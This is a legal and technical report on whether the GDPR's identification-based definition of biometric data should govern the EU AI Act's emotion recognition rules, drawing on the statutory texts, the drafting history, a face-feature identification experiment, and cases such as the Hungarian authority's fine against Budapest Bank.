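# Should the GDPR's definition of biometric data govern the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition?

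## The two laws and the question between them

Emotion recognition software estimates what people feel from signals such as the face, the voice or the heart rate. Two European Union laws apply to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, governs the sale and use of AI systems. Both laws define "biometric data", roughly as data that technical processing extracts from a person's body or behaviour. The GDPR definition covers such data only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act omits that condition, and its rules on emotion recognition use the broader definition. The question is whether the narrower GDPR definition should govern those rules too, because the answer determines which systems they cover.

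A call centre that takes complaints for an electricity company might use software that turns the pitch and volume of each caller's voice into an anger score, so that a supervisor can join the call when the score gets too high. The software doesn't try to identify callers, but the company knows who they are because they have typed in their account numbers. The company therefore has a record that a named customer was angry on a particular day, although it could hardly use the pitch and volume figures alone to distinguish that customer from another. Those figures are probably not biometric data under the GDPR's definition, in which case the GDPR's strictest rules don't apply to them on that ground. They probably do meet the AI Act's definition of biometric data, which would make the software an emotion recognition system.

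Real call centres come close to this invented example. *Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021) says that customer calls are commonly recorded and stored, and lists whether the customer got angry among the things evaluators rate. Software now does much of this rating, and it can score every call, whereas supervisors used to listen to a sample. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis. Union representatives told the researchers that the scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

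That survey is better evidence that calls are scored in general than that callers' voices are scored for anger. It covers agents rather than callers, and it was done in the UK, which has left the EU. Developers and managers also typically assured staff that the software analyses only the technical content of a conversation, though many of the representatives doubted this and suspected that tone counted too.

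### Inferring anger and recognising a caller

A system that reads emotion from a voice works in four steps. It starts with a recording, which is a long series of numbers tracing the sound wave. It then computes features, which are measurements that summarise how the person is speaking. The system in *Human-Guided Reasoning with Large Language Models for Vietnamese Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses three kinds: pitch, whose variations correlate with emotional intensity; energy, which captures loudness and correlates with arousal; and a compact description of how the sound spreads across frequencies. *Towards interpretable emotion recognition* (2025) uses a much larger, standard set of 6,373 features. The set is built from 65 basic measurements that vary over time and another 65 that track how those change. The software then computes statistics on these, such as extremes and quantiles,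 so that every utterance yields the same number of features, whatever its length.

In the third step, developers train a classifier, a program that maps the list of features to an emotion. They use utterances already labelled with emotions such as "anger" or "sadness", and adjust the classifier until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. In the last step, the trained classifier receives a new call and produces a label, or a score for each possible label.

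The training labels come from people who listened to recordings and judged the speaker's emotion. Li (2025) notes in an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, that listeners differ a good deal in these judgements, so developers usually need several annotators for each sample. An anger score is therefore closer to a prediction of how listeners would describe the caller than to a measurement of what the caller feels.

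Speaker recognition also turns a recording into a list of numbers, but unlike the anger scorer, it needs a stored sample of the person. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) describes the procedure. A trained function *g* converts speech into a list of numbers, often called a voiceprint. When people register, the system stores a voiceprint *z*ᵢ for each of them. For a new recording *x*, the system computes *g*(*x*) and finds the closest stored *z*ᵢ. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system reports that registered person as the speaker; otherwise it treats the speaker as unknown.

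A bank needs only one comparison to check whether a caller is the customer she claims to be. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that the system compares the new recording with the template the customer left at enrolment. The AI Act calls this one-to-one check "biometric verification". It separately defines "biometric identification", which compares a person's data with those of many people in a database.

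The call centre's anger scorer would work exactly as before if the centre deleted every past recording, but a recognition system could not identify anyone without stored templates. A recognition system should also return the same identity for a woman whether she is calm or shouting, while an anger scorer should give her a different score in each state and give an equally angry stranger the same score as her. This report uses "trait inference" to mean deducing a characteristic or state of a person, such as age or mood, without establishing who the person is.

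In practice the line between the two is less clear. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews decades of work on speaker recognition and rejects the idea that each person has a stable and unique vocal imprint. A recorded voice varies with health, mood, age and the telephone line, and comparing two recordings gives evidence of identity, never certainty. "Unique identification" in the GDPR can therefore hardly require certainty, since no voice data would then qualify. The review also cites studies in which the numbers computed to recognise speakers contained other information about the recording. The same data may thus serve more than one task, which matters when a legal definition depends on what data can do.

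### The definitions side by side

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data very broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name, an account number or a location can be enough to make someone identifiable. The complaint call and the anger score are both personal data because they are linked to an account. The "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process such data, which here is the electricity company if it runs its own call centre. A controller must have a legal ground, such as a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own, and must respect the person's rights, including the right to access the data.

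The GDPR has stricter rules for special category data. Article 9(1) forbids the processing of data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and a few other matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. The list does not mention emotions, and it covers biometric data only where the processing serves "the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", a requirement that is not part of the definition of biometric data. None of the ten exceptions covers a company's ordinary commercial interests, so if the call centre's anger scores were special category data, the company would in practice have to ask each caller for explicit consent.

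The AI Act is organised around products and their uses. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The firm that sells the anger-scoring software is the provider, and the electricity company is the deployer. A company that built the tool for its own use would be both. Much depends on the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, reproduces these definitions and the one for biometric data, which follows the GDPR's almost word for word.

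| Element of the definition | GDPR, Article 4(14) | AI Act, Article 3(34) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | "personal data" | the same |
| Origin | "resulting from specific technical processing" | the same |
| Subject matter | "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" of a person | the same |
| Identification condition | the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person | none |
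| Examples | facial images, fingerprint ("dactyloscopic") data | the same |

Article 3(39) of the Act then defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people "on the basis of their biometric data". Recital 18 adds a list of emotions that includes anger. (Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation but are not binding rules.) Under the recital, a raised voice is not in itself an emotion, so software that only reports that a caller has become louder falls outside the definition, while software that infers from the loudness that the caller is angry falls within it.

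The call centre's pitch and volume figures meet every element that the two definitions share. They belong to an identifiable caller, software has extracted them from the raw sound, and they describe how a body behaves. The two results differ only because of the identification condition, which is separate from the identity requirement in the first row of the table. The figures are personal data because the account number lets the company find out whose they are, whereas the identification condition concerns whether the figures themselves could single out the caller. The AI Act's definition drops that condition but still requires personal data, so a system that measured the voices of passers-by whom nobody could trace would process no biometric data under either law.

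The AI Act regulates emotion recognition at three levels. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Most other emotion recognition is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, and the Act permits it subject to requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people that such a system is being used on them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for the Act's transparency duties.

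The two laws apply side by side. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few specific provisions, so an emotion recognition system that complies with the Act may still break data protection law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment changed neither of the definitions in question. The GDPR is also being revised. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the Council, which represents the member states, wants to keep the existing definition of personal data.

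### Three questions in one

The question of whether the GDPR's definition should govern the AI Act's rules combines three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is what should count as biometric data. The word long referred to ways of recognising people, and identification carries its own danger because people can change a password but not a face. On that view, the identification condition captures what is special about the category. The opposing view is that analysing a person's body is intrusive whatever the purpose. Lawne, in *Biometrics in the EU*, describes businesses that analyse faces to gauge customers' sentiment or evaluate job candidates, and employers that measure how well staff are concentrating. None of these uses requires identifying anyone.

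Another question is which uses the law should restrict. Someone may hold that "biometric" ought to mean "identifying" and still want strict limits on anger scores, since a legislature can regulate the inference of emotions without relying on the word "biometric". It could even write a rule that covers any inference about a person's feelings, whatever data it came from. Conversely, someone who favours a wide definition of biometric data need not support banning everything within it. The AI Act treats the same anger-scoring software differently depending on whether it scores customers or employees.

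The remaining question is how to read the Act as it stands, and here a court has less freedom than a legislature. Article 3 defines "personal data", "profiling" and "special categories of personal data" by reference to the GDPR. For biometric data, the legislature instead wrote a definition without the identification condition, which suggests that it wanted a different meaning. Yet according to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page, the term should be "interpreted in light of" the GDPR's notion. The recital's next sentence favours a different meaning, because it lists emotion recognition among the things biometric data can make possible. The justification for the high-risk list is no clearer. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page bases it on the premise that biometric data are a special category of personal data, but under Article 9 GDPR that is true only where the purpose is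 to identify someone.

Santalu, in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?*, takes the Act's definition of biometric data to be broader than the GDPR's, mainly because most emotion recognition systems neither need to identify anyone nor can. Reading the GDPR's identification condition into the Act would therefore exclude most of them from the definition meant to cover them. It would also produce odd results. A provider that extracted thousands of features from each voice might fall under the Act, because such a detailed profile could perhaps single out a speaker, while a provider that used only pitch and volume would not. Yet both sell a tool that labels callers as angry, and the cruder tool may well be wrong more often.

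## How the GDPR defines biometric data, and whether emotion data meets the test

In 2012, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR, European data protection authorities were discussing software that detects emotions. The Article 29 Working Party, an independent advisory body of representatives from the national authorities, addressed it in *Avis 3/2012 sur l’évolution des technologies biométriques* (Opinion 3/2012 in English). The Working Party observed that makers of biometric systems were moving beyond identification towards "reconnaissance flexible", or soft recognition, meaning the detection of how people behave or what they need.

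The Working Party's example of a system that doesn't identify anyone was a billboard that chooses an advertisement according to the viewer's age or sex. The software assigns the viewer to a group without needing a name. The Working Party called this categorisation and treated it as a further function of biometric systems, alongside identification and verification. It also mentioned new techniques that measure how a person reacts to a situation or a test and match the reaction to a psychological profile. It warned that some systems could secretly collect information about people's emotional state and thereby reveal details of their health. A month earlier, the Article 29 Working Party (2012) had also listed categorisation as a use of facial recognition in an opinion on that technology.

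Yet Opinion 3/2012 defines biometric data as characteristics that are both measurable and unique to the person. The Working Party had used this formula since 2007. An angry expression or an estimated age of 40 is not unique to one person, though a face may be. *Emerging Biometric Modalities and their Use* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2022) reads the formula as requiring unique features, however they are used. On that reading, it covers the face in front of the billboard but not traits that many people share.

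### How the identification condition entered the GDPR

Jasserand (2016), in *Legal Nature of Biometric Data*, traces how the GDPR's definition was drafted. Neither the EU's 1995 data protection directive nor Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, mentions biometric data. The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR, published before the Working Party adopted its opinion in April 2012, already contained the identification condition. It covered data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics "which allow their unique identification". The final text also requires that the data result from "specific technical processing", and it changes "allow" to "allow or confirm". Jasserand reads both verbs as describing recognition, taking "allow" to mean finding out who an unknown person is and "confirm" to mean checking a claimed identity.

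The institutions disagreed for longer about whether biometric data should be special category data. The Commission left them off the list but added genetic data, citing a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about British police who kept the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people. The judges thought fingerprints contained less information than DNA. In March 2014 the European Parliament voted to add biometric data to the list, with no condition about purpose. The Council's position of June 2015 left them off again. The words "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" appeared only in the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Jasserand found the same idea in the 2013 draft commentary on a planned revision of Convention 108, which treated as sensitive "solely the processing which will lead to the unique identification of an individual".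 She infers that the negotiators aligned the GDPR with that revision.

She also calls the legislature's intention difficult to reconstruct, so any explanation of the condition is partly a guess. The most likely explanation is that it reflects the concerns of the time. The disputes in her account concern passports, border databases and police fingerprint files, and in a 2013 passport case the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that biometric data allow people "to be identified with precision". Her account does not mention emotion analysis, although the Working Party had raised it. The condition is therefore poor evidence that the legislature considered emotion recognition software and thought it harmless.

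Engineers use the term more broadly than the GDPR does. The international vocabulary standard for biometrics, ISO/IEC 2382-37, counts images as biometric data at any stage of processing, as the law professor Els Kindt points out in Biometric Update's *Biometrics beyond encryption*. She adds that some data protection authorities disagree. Under the standard, a portrait suitable for face recognition is biometric data as soon as the camera has saved it. The data also don't have to be attributable to a particular person, as Jasserand notes, so a collection of anonymous iris scans would qualify.

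The ISO standard's breadth gives only limited support to a wide legal definition. The standard is broad about the format of the data, but it defines "biometrics" as the automatic recognition of people. Bisztray and colleagues criticize both the standard and the GDPR for treating recognition as the only function of a biometric system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2021), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, provides a better precedent for including emotions. It called facial emotion recognition a biometrics technology even though the technology's primary goal is not identification.

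### A capability test and a purpose test

The GDPR applies both a capability test and a purpose test for unique identification. Under Article 4(14), data are biometric if they can identify someone uniquely, whatever the controller wants them for. Article 9(1) makes biometric data special category data only if the controller processes them in order to identify someone uniquely. Data have to pass both tests before the stricter rules apply on this ground. Data that pass only the first meet the definition of biometric data but, as Bisztray and colleagues point out, get no more protection than an email address.

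The capability test is stricter than the definition of personal data. Jasserand argues that "unique identification" is the highest degree of identification, and that the data must therefore relate to a person who is identified, not merely identifiable. As with voices, this cannot require certainty, since nobody has even shown that no two people share a fingerprint. The GDPR doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

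The GDPR doesn't define "specific technical processing" either. The nearest thing to an explanation is Recital 51, under which a photograph counts as biometric data only once it has gone through a technical process that makes it possible to identify the person or check a claimed identity. The Irish government relied on this in July 2018, in an answer published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2018), when it argued that collecting a simple JPEG photograph and printing it on the country's Public Services Card did not involve special category data. Under the recital's test, running face-matching software on the same photograph would make it biometric data.

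Lawyers disagree about when a photograph becomes biometric data. Bisztray and colleagues hold that taking and storing a picture is not enough and that the relevant processing begins when software extracts features from it. Jasserand thinks an image can itself be biometric data if it is good enough for face recognition, which depends on factors such as lighting and resolution. The GDPR's definition partly supports her view because it gives "facial images" as an example of biometric data, but Recital 51 fits the other view better. Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data*, describe a practical result of the recital: an organisation can keep a central collection of staff portraits on ordinary grounds such as its legitimate interests, although portraits can reveal ethnicity or illness. They also point out that the directive on police use of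 data has the same definition of biometric data but no equivalent of Recital 51, so some images may be biometric data under the directive but not under the GDPR.

Scholars also disagree about the purpose test. Some, including Kindt, have read "uniquely identifying" in Article 9(1) as covering only the search for an unknown person, which would exclude one-to-one verification. Jasserand reads it as covering both. Sumer and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, has taken the wider view and that Spain's data protection authority now follows it.

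### One face image, two uses

Suppose a woman photographs her face to unlock her phone. A company's face-unlock software reduces the face to a template and compares it with the one she stored when she set up the phone. The new template is made to confirm that she is the phone's owner, so it passes the capability test. On the Board's view, it also passes the purpose test, so the company needs an Article 9 exception, such as her explicit consent. On the narrower view, the template is biometric data but not special category data.

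The woman then uploads the same picture to a wellness app that scores her mood. The app handles three things that might be biometric data:

- The score itself, say 70% sad, fits millions of people and cannot identify anyone.
- The photograph could identify her, but under Recital 51 it doesn't count until software has processed it in a way that allows identification, though Jasserand might count it already if it is sharp enough.
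- The features that the software computes on the way from the picture to the score result from technical processing and describe her face. Whether they pass the capability test depends on whether they could tell her apart from other people.

The purpose test is easier to apply. The app processes all three to infer how she feels, not to identify her, so Article 9(1) doesn't apply on the ground of biometric data. This is true even though she has logged in. As Bisztray and colleagues stress, her username identifies her but is not biometric data, and the analysis of her face serves another purpose. The app could therefore keep a record of a named woman's moods over several years, drawn entirely from her face, without triggering the rule on biometric data.

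The GDPR's principle of data minimisation offers some protection. A controller should use no more data than its purpose requires, so features meant for scoring mood should not be able to identify anyone. But Bisztray and colleagues argue that this protection also has a gap, because the controller doesn't have to remove identifying information if the features would be useless without it. The controller may then hold data that could confirm a person's identity but isn't subject to Article 9.

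The capability test makes little difference to the wellness app under the GDPR, because the app fails the purpose test anyway. But if the GDPR's definition governed the AI Act, only the capability test would carry over, because the Act's rules on emotion recognition don't refer to Article 9. Whether those rules covered the app would then depend entirely on whether its features could identify people.

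### Can an emotion model tell people apart?

Researchers can measure whether such features can identify people, and Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, did so for faces. The paper, published in May 2026, mainly concerns software that estimates age, but one of the 14 models it tests, from the face analysis package DeepFace, classifies emotions. For comparison, Marshalkin included ArcFace, a model trained to recognise people.

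The method turns every model into an improvised face recognition system. A neural network processes a picture in a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the one before. Marshalkin took the numbers from layers throughout each network and averaged them over the area of the picture, which gave one list of numbers per photograph and layer. To compare two photographs with lists *a* and *b*, the test computes their cosine similarity,

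*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction. If *s* exceeds a threshold, the system declares that both photographs show the same person.

The system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing *different* people that the system declares to be the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the *same* person, known as genuine pairs, that it fails to match. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a fair comparison fixes one and measures the other. Marshalkin set each model's threshold to give a false match rate of 1%. This is lenient compared with the EU's standard for face verification at its external borders, which requires a false non-match rate below 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%.

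Marshalkin used three standard collections of photograph pairs. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the easiest of the three, consists of ordinary pictures of public figures, with 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. The pairs in AgeDB-30 show people at ages 30 years apart, and those in CFP-FP combine a frontal view with a profile.

Of 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person in Labeled Faces in the Wild, ArcFace failed to match about 7 (0.23%), while the DeepFace emotion model, even at its best-performing layer, failed to match about 2,628 (87.6%).

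The emotion model's features still carry some information about identity. The model accepted about 372 genuine pairs, whereas random guessing would accept about 1% of all pairs, including 30 genuine ones. Some of that excess may come from similar poses or lighting in two pictures of the same person. On the two harder collections, the model missed 96.4% and 97.9% of genuine pairs, close to the 99% that guessing would miss.

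This weak signal would be of little use for finding anyone. In a database of 10,000 strangers plus the person sought, a threshold strict enough to produce about one false match would have a false match rate of 0.01%. At that threshold, the error rates on the easiest collection suggest that ArcFace would find the right person more than 99 times in 100, and the emotion model once or twice. These figures are rough because 3,000 pairs are too few to measure such a low rate reliably, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion. The features of this emotion model do not "allow or confirm" unique identification in any ordinary sense.

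### What a determined user could extract

Averaging may discard information about identity that a better method could extract. Marshalkin therefore ran a second experiment, which froze each original network so that it could not change and attached a new component to its last layer. The component was trained on a large collection of faces labelled by identity, and learned to recognise people by combining the frozen network's features. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs that some of the models missed, again at a false match rate of 1%.

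| Model | Easiest collection, before | Easiest collection, after | 30-year age gap, after | Frontal and profile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace emotion model | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Commercial age estimator | 27 | 2 | 67 | 28 |
| DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model | 37 | 3 | 68 | 36 |
| ImageNet classifier, trained on everyday objects | 76 | 9 | 88 | 56 |
| SSR-Net, a small age estimator | 95 | 81 | 98 | 96 |

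The emotion model did not improve, which suggests that its last layer has discarded most of what distinguishes one face from another. The commercial age estimator's error rate fell from 27% to 2%, so its features contained a good deal of information about identity on ordinary photographs, even though its makers trained it to estimate age. It still fell well short of official standards. At a false match rate of 0.01%, which US federal guidelines require for checking identity, it missed 17% of genuine pairs on the easiest collection, and the recommended maximum is 5%.

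Marshalkin thinks features do not "allow" identification if someone first has to train an extra component to extract identity from them. On this view, the extended model is a new face recognition system, and the possibility of building it doesn't show what the original model does. If the possibility of extracting identity were enough, the argument goes, every photograph would be biometric data, since a face recognition system can extract identity from photographs too, and Recital 51 rules that out.

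The comparison with photographs is a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Recital 51 excludes photographs that haven't yet undergone the relevant kind of processing, whereas software has already processed the features inside a network. For personal data in general, the GDPR also considers the means that a controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, including the available technology. If the same approach applied to Article 4(14), the ease of training the extra component would matter. The result would also depend on which layer the component was attached to. The first layers are closer to the original picture, so a component attached there might recover more than one attached to the last.

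Marshalkin also argues that the features exist only for milliseconds before the software discards them, and that regulators should treat such data differently from stored templates. The definition in Article 4(14) has no condition about duration, and Marshalkin quotes guidance from the UK's data protection authority that information can be biometric "regardless of how long it exists for". The proposal makes sense for assessing risk, since an organisation cannot later search a database it never created. But it would change the test, and it would not help firms that keep the features, for instance to improve their models.

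For emotion recognition, the table's most important comparison is between the first and third rows. A developer can build a mood scorer from a small network trained only for that task, or add a mood classifier to a general-purpose model such as DINOv3. Both products could give the same faces the same scores, but the second would compute features that make it far easier to recognise people. Marshalkin's figures suggest that this difference can be large for faces. Under a capability test, the second product might therefore process biometric data while the first might not, and the same inconsistency arises for products that analyse voices.

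The experiment is a narrow basis for general conclusions about emotion software because it includes only one emotion model, a small one of an older design. Newer products may well use larger networks. Marshalkin concedes that a model built on a frozen face recognition network "would retain identity by construction", and adds that nobody deploys such a model for age estimation, but gives no such assurance for emotion recognition. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which makes the commercial age estimator, and therefore has an interest in concluding that age estimators don't process biometric data. That interest is more of a concern for the interpretation than for the measurements, because the DeepFace model is not a Sumsub product, the photograph collections are widely available, and the least convenient result in the table is for Sumsub's own estimator.

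### Voices, heartbeats and brain signals

The face results may not hold for the call centre's anger scorer, but the same kind of test would work for speech. A tester would measure how similar an emotion model's features are across pairs of recordings, then count how often the system wrongly matches two different speakers or fails to match two recordings of the same speaker. Each speaker's recordings would have to include different moods, because otherwise two recordings might match only because the speaker was angry in both.

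Evidence from speaker recognition is suggestive at best. The studies reviewed by Yang and colleagues found that numbers computed to recognise a speaker also contain other information about the recording. That doesn't establish that numbers computed to detect anger can identify the speaker. DeepFace's emotion model shows why this shouldn't be assumed, because a network trained for a narrow task can discard information the task doesn't need. A handful of pitch and loudness figures probably identifies a caller poorly. A product built on a large general speech model could resemble DINOv3 more than DeepFace, but the product would have to be tested to find out.

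Signals from inside the body may be more identifying. Bisztray and colleagues describe electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, as distinctive enough to recognise people, unlike pupil size or the time someone spends watching a video, which can also indicate an emotional reaction but are shared by many people. They make the point in passing and give no error rates. Jasserand mentions a PayPal executive who predicted in 2015 that payment systems would move from fingerprints to "heartbeat and vein recognition", although PayPal denied developing anything of the kind. Both remarks are much weaker evidence than Marshalkin's measurements. But if EEG recordings are that distinctive, a headset that infers frustration from brain signals could process biometric data under Article 4(14) even if a camera that infers it from a face did not.

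Even then the headset would fail the purpose test in Article 9(1), because its maker wants to detect frustration and has no need to identify the wearer. The stricter rules could still apply, because health data are special category data whatever the purpose of the processing. Bisztray and colleagues think heart signals qualify as health data more clearly than most physiological measurements. They caution against treating emotion data in general as health data, and cite Kindt's observation that the GDPR neither confirms nor rules this out.

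## Emotion detection under the GDPR before the AI Act

After the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the purpose test in Article 9(1) mattered more for emotion software than the capability test did. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) interpreted the purpose test in its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019). Under paragraph 80, processing falls outside Article 9 when its purpose is to distinguish between categories of people and not to identify anyone uniquely. The EDPB gives the example of a shop owner tailoring advertisements to the age and gender of customers on camera. Article 9 doesn't apply if the system only detects those characteristics to classify people and creates no templates for identifying them.

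Marshalkin calls this the "classification exception" and describes it as the primary legal basis for age estimation systems in Europe, though it only removes the need for one of the ten exceptions in Article 9. The shop owner still needs a legal basis under Article 6. The example doesn't mention emotions, but the same reasoning extends to them, since a camera that sorts customers into "happy" and "bored" doesn't identify them any more than one that sorts them by age.

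The exception does not cover a shop that stores face templates to recognise returning customers and keep showing them personalised advertisements. According to the guidelines, this is unique identification, apparently even if the shop never learns the customers' names. A shop that used a mood camera to check whether the same woman was happier on her second visit would therefore need to meet one of Article 9's exceptions. The guidelines also apply Article 9 to footage that a controller analyses to deduce other special category data, such as someone's political opinions from their presence at a strike.

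Marshalkin sees a tension between this exception and the EDPB's 2022 guidelines on facial recognition, which apply Article 9 to authentication as well as identification. Marshalkin also reports that some national authorities now read the exception more narrowly. The tension looks slight for emotion software, because authentication means checking who someone is, which the mood camera doesn't do.

### The Budapest Bank decision

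The electricity company's anger scorer closely resembles a real system used by Budapest Bank in Hungary. The bank recorded all its customer service calls, and software analysed the new recordings every night. According to the Hungarian data protection authority's summary on the EDPB's website, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the software searched for keywords and estimated each customer's emotional state, then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Designated employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. According to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), the software measured the speed, volume and tone of speech, as well as silences and people talking over each other. It stored the results with the recordings for 45 days,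 and the bank also used them to assess its call centre staff.

The authority, known by its Hungarian initials NAIH, learned of the system during another case and opened an investigation in 2021. The investigation covered the system's use from May 2018 to September 2021. The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data, but the GDPR applied because, as NAIH pointed out, each call had a unique number that linked it to a customer.

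Whether Article 9 applied is less clear. Neither NAIH's *Annual Report 2021* nor the summary on the EDPB's website describes the voice data as biometric or lists a breach of Article 9. This omission isn't a ruling, but it suggests that NAIH treated the anger estimates as ordinary personal data. The bank had never asked customers for explicit consent, so a breach of Article 9 would have been one of the easiest to establish if NAIH had regarded the data as special category data. Ordinary personal data is also the classification to expect under the purpose test, because the bank could already trace each call to a customer and wanted to know how that customer felt.

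The breaches that NAIH did find were extensive. The table sets them beside the facts that best explain them.

| GDPR provision | What it requires | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 5(1)(a) and 6(1) | Lawful, fair and transparent processing on a valid legal ground | Relied on its own interests without properly weighing those of its customers |
| Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Use of data only for specified purposes or compatible ones | Told customers about quality control and complaint prevention, but also analysed calls to retain customers and make staff more efficient |
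| Articles 12(1) and 13 | Clear information for the people concerned | Gave customers no meaningful information about the voice analysis |
| Article 21(1) and (2) | A right to object, including to direct marketing | Had no technical means of letting anyone object |
| Articles 24(1) and 25(1) and (2) | Effective safeguards, built into the system | Provided safeguards only on paper |

The most damaging finding concerned the bank's legal ground for the processing, which was its legitimate interests in keeping customers and running its operations efficiently. A company relying on this ground must weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, but NAIH found that the bank had shown only that the analysis was useful to itself. In NAIH's view, only free and informed consent could have justified the processing, and the bank had never given customers the chance to consent.

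The software's poor performance also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports that NAIH found the software bad at predicting customers' emotions. NAIH thought that organisations could use AI to assess people's emotional state only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as treating some patients. It dealt with accuracy as part of proportionality and did not list a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle. As Lewis Silkin describes NAIH's reasoning, such an inadequate tool could not achieve the bank's aims in a way proportionate to customers' rights.

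In February 2022, NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and fined it 250 million forints (about €650,000). DLA Piper describes this as the highest data protection fine in Hungary up to that time. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision.

### Cameras in France and age estimation in Britain

In July 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, set out its position on a similar technology, "augmented" cameras in public places. Their software analyses images automatically, for instance to count people or estimate their age. The CNIL distinguished these cameras from facial recognition, which processes biometric data to identify or authenticate people. But it observed that passers-by usually have no practical way to object to the analysis, and that many such systems would therefore need specific legal authorisation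 unless they served only to produce statistics.

The CNIL took a similar view in July 2025 of cameras that estimated customers' ages in French tobacco shops. Marshalkin reports that the cameras analysed every customer continuously. They worked locally and stored nothing, but the CNIL still declared them "neither necessary nor proportionate". It did not decide whether they processed biometric data, which was unnecessary because they failed under the ordinary rules.

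The UK kept the GDPR's text in its national law after leaving the EU, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the same definitions. In October 2022 the ICO publicly warned organisations against emotion analysis technologies. It said they were immature and could discriminate, and that it had yet to see one that satisfied data protection law.

In the same year as that warning, the ICO reached a more favourable conclusion about age estimation. Yoti, a British company that estimates age from facial images, had taken part in the ICO's regulatory sandbox, which advises firms on new products. Marshalkin quotes the ICO's finding that Yoti's product "does not result in the processing of special category data", because nobody used it to identify people uniquely. The ICO did not decide whether the product created biometric data under Article 4(14), a question it considered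 outside the project's scope.

The same reasoning would apply to mood estimates, so the ICO needed another ground for objecting to emotion analysis, and it relied largely on doubts that the technology works. A company can't check an estimate of anger against a document, as it can check an estimate of age against a birth certificate, so it is harder for the company to show that its product is accurate enough to justify the intrusion.

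The ICO returned to the definition in guidance of March 2024. According to Marshalkin, the ICO accepts in this guidance that data may be biometric if they make it possible to identify someone, even if the controller doesn't intend to. The ICO also explains that the identification has to come from the data themselves, "with accuracy", and not from other information the organisation holds, such as a caller's account number.

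### What protects people when Article 9 does not

Budapest Bank shows that the rest of the GDPR can be enough to stop an emotion recognition system. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, by the research and advocacy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, reviewed more than 70 court judgments, decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions. It similarly concluded that courts and authorities had used the GDPR's general principles effectively even where the special rule on automated decisions did not apply.

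That rule, Article 22, protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It probably played no part in the outcome of the Hungarian case. NAIH did not list it among the provisions infringed, and accepted that the software made no direct decisions and only supplied a basis for what the staff did next. Lewis Silkin, however, reports that NAIH found automated decision-making because the software influenced the employees who chose whom to call, and criticises this finding as hard to reconcile with the word "solely".

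Many emotion recognition products would avoid Article 22 in the same way, since they give a score to a supervisor or recruiter who then decides. But according to the Forum, authorities look at how the whole organisation works, including reporting lines and staff training, to see whether human involvement is meaningful. A supervisor who always follows the score may not count as meaningful human involvement.

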